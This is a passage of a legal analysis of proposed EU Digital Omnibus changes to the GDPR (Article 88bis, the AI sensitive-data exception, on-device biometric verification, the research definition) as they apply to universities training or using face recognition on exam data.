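Formally, Article 88bis changes little. According to KIberblick, it states that developers and operators of AI may process personal data on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). That provision would still require them to weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned. The EDPB's final guidelines on Article 6(1)(f), adopted on 10 November 2026, keep the three-step test of legitimate interest, necessity and balancing. A controller should complete and document this assessment before it starts processing. Article 88bis would help an exam supplier only with the first step, which the supplier would normally pass anyway.

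Critics expect a much larger effect. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the privacy organisation led by Max Schrems, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". noyb argues that the law would automatically assume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company uses data "in the context of AI". That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which keeps the balancing test, though a supplier would certainly cite the article as evidence that legislators value AI development.

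noyb has a better point about safeguards. The Commission's proposal included an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The Council refers instead to Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR, which apply anyway. Suppose 150 of 3,000 students object to a supplier's use of their selfies. Under the Commission's version, the supplier would have to leave all 150 out. Under the weaker right in Article 21, it could turn some of them down.

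Europe's education unions made a similar argument about students in September, in response to a leaked draft. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) warns that the article would let educational software companies use data far beyond the purpose for which a school collected it. According to ETUCE, the draft dropped the Commission's exclusion for children and its protections on data minimisation, transparency and objection. The October text at least mentions the right to object. Article 6(1)(f) still gives children's interests particular weight, but this does not help most university students, who are adults. A supplier would still have to pass the compatibility test in Article 6(4) before reusing exam data for training, which ETUCE overlooks when it claims that companies "will be able to exploit" student data.

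Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Not all three were defending stricter privacy rules. According to Rudl, Germany wanted an impact assessment of the changes to the cookie rules, and wanted websites to be free to repeat a cookie request after three months instead of four. KIberblick adds that the German government considered trade secrets too weakly protected. None of these objections concerns training on faces. noyb writes that Germany supported the AI article, which it could do while voting against the whole package for other reasons. Austria's and Estonia's reasons are less clear. AAVIT, an industry association that welcomed the delay, reports in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that Austria had joined Germany and six other states in June in asking for more time.

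### A university that collects labelled faces on purpose

Suppose a private university asks 3,000 students for ten selfies each, labels the pictures by student and trains its own face recognition model. Article 88bis would confirm that it can try to rely on legitimate interest. A public university still could not do so for its public tasks, because Article 6(1)(f) excludes them.

If training on faces counts as sensitive processing, the university also needs an Article 9 exception, and the proposed exception for AI would not help. KIberblick explains that it covers only incidental, residual sensitive data in the training data, not sensitive data collected deliberately. A developer that finds sensitive data would have to delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

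The purpose of this university's dataset is to provide labelled faces. If the university applied the exception's rules to them, it would have to delete all 30,000 pictures and have nothing left to train on. It also could not use the fallback by arguing that the model needs the faces, because the fallback is for data that a developer would delete if it could.

The exception better suits developers that collect sensitive data unintentionally. A company that trains transcription software on 10,000 oral exam recordings might discover that 40 students mention an illness. The software would work just as well without those 40 recordings, but if the company notices only after training, it may be unable to remove the information without rebuilding the model. The Council's May draft gave re-engineering the model as an example of disproportionate effort, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency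 of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The same draft excluded data collected through prompts, so a company could not have used the exception for what students typed into its chatbot.

A supplier that selects exam recordings because they contain faces, and sorts them by student, is deliberately collecting those faces for training, even if it originally made the recordings to check identities. The supplier might still argue that the original purpose makes any biometric data in the training set incidental. The EDPB and EDPS asked legislators to clarify the scope of the exception, and an explicit rule on this point would prevent that argument.

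The Omnibus also leaves open whether training a recognition model falls under Article 9. The proposed exception for AI training suggests that the ban already applies to some AI training, but not necessarily to training on biometric data. The exception covers every kind of sensitive data, including health and religious data, which Article 9 protects whatever the purpose of the processing. The article covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely.

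### A template that stays on the student's phone

In the second situation, a student's phone stores her template and runs the face check, and the university receives only the result.

This is the clearest case for the sole-control exception, and Clifford Chance gives on-device face recognition as its example. The exception would let the university use the check without having to prove that the student's explicit consent was freely given. That would be a considerable change, because consent has been invalid in several countries where students depend on their university. In Italy, where the regulator rejects consent for such checks and demands a specific law, an exception in the GDPR could partly make up for the lack of one. The university would still need a legal basis under Article 6, and Article 9(4) would presumably still let member states add conditions for biometric data.

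The exception would not have covered the universities in Catalonia, Italy or Erfurt, because none of them left control of the face check with the student. Sole control should mean that the student decides when the phone uses the template and can delete it at any time, and that nobody else can read it. A supplier that keeps a copy on its server to help students who lose their phones would probably fail this test if it could use the copy without them. The Commission's wording extends slightly beyond the phone example. It is enough for the student alone to control the means needed for verification, so an encrypted template on a server could qualify if only the student holds the key.

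Even then, the university would have to justify the check. The EDPB and EDPS want controllers to use a less intrusive method where one is available and effective. They also want to delete a phrase describing the processing as unlikely to create significant risks, and they note that an impact assessment will still be necessary. The Council's May draft likewise allowed biometric verification only where necessary and proportionate, with appropriate safeguards. A university would therefore have to explain, much as it does now, why an invigilator could not look at an identity card instead.

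The harder problem is security. Sole control works well for a banking app because the customer and the bank both want to keep thieves out, but a student may want an impostor to take her exam. If she controls the template, she can enrol a friend's face, and the phone will then match the friend to the template. To prevent this, a member of staff could check her identity card and watch her enrol, after which the app would lock the template and report any replacement. She could still delete the template, but she would have to enrol again under supervision before the next exam.

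The university would also know less about the system's errors, because it would receive refusals without the pictures needed to explain them. To find the causes, it would need volunteers.

The exception covers only confirming a student's identity. A supplier that copied her template into a training set would end her sole control of it. Federated learning would also fall outside the exception, because her phone would be processing her facial data to improve the supplier's product.

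### A laboratory that reuses exam recordings

The Commission's proposal would define scientific research as "any research which can also support innovation", including technological development, according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). Research with a commercial aim could still qualify. The definition would affect, for example, whether a university's computer science laboratory could use the GDPR's special rules for research when studying last year's exam recordings to learn why a face check fails.

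A study of failed face checks should meet this definition, even if a company pays for it. A study that repeats an earlier one is less certain to qualify, because the words "can also" leave it unclear whether research must be capable of supporting innovation or whether this is optional. For example, the laboratory might check a supplier's claim that its system wrongly refuses only 2% of students. Such checks are among the best reasons for keeping exam recordings, but the result may only confirm the claim and support no innovation.

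Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* addresses this problem. The association, which represents research funders and research organisations, wants legislators to define research by its methods instead of its expected usefulness. In its statement of 27 November 2026, it welcomes the progress in the Council's text but asks for further changes so that the definition also recognises basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, points out that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions, and that copyright law may borrow whatever definition the GDPR adopts.

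The definition would help suppliers less than it might seem to. A supplier that adjusts its model before each release and calls the work research can cite the Commission's acceptance of commercial aims, but it must still show that the work is research. The EDPB and EDPS support a common definition partly because it would increase legal certainty, and they asked for clearer limits on what counts as research.

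Even if the laboratory's work qualified as research, any use of sensitive biometric data under the research exception in Article 9 would still have to be based on a Union or national law, which a definition of research does not supply.

Clifford Chance reports that the Commission's research provisions include a limited exception from the duty to inform, which may make it easier to avoid telling students about the reuse. Universities should rarely need the exception for recent exams, because they have those students' email addresses.

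Replacing names with codes is also unlikely to take the laboratory's exam recordings outside the GDPR. The Council kept the definition of personal data, which the EDPB and EDPS had strongly urged legislators not to narrow, but it added an Article 25a on pseudonymised data. KIberblick explains that such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. A laboratory within the same university is normally part of the same controller, so it is not a third party. An outside company would be a third party, but exam recordings show faces, and a company with face recognition software can often identify them. Coded keystroke timings are more likely to qualify as non-personal for the company, provided that it has no other typing samples from the same students to compare them with.

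### Where Parliament stands

Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. It largely keeps an earlier draft's proposed safeguards for people's rights and for automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). A draft report does not bind Parliament, and Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political camps were still far apart in October.

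Rudl and KIberblick expect Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It will then negotiate a common text with the Council and the Commission, and both Parliament and the Council must approve the result. Any of the four provisions could change again or disappear, as Article 88c did for a few weeks in the spring. A university that plans to train a model on pictures from its January exams has to justify the training under the current GDPR.
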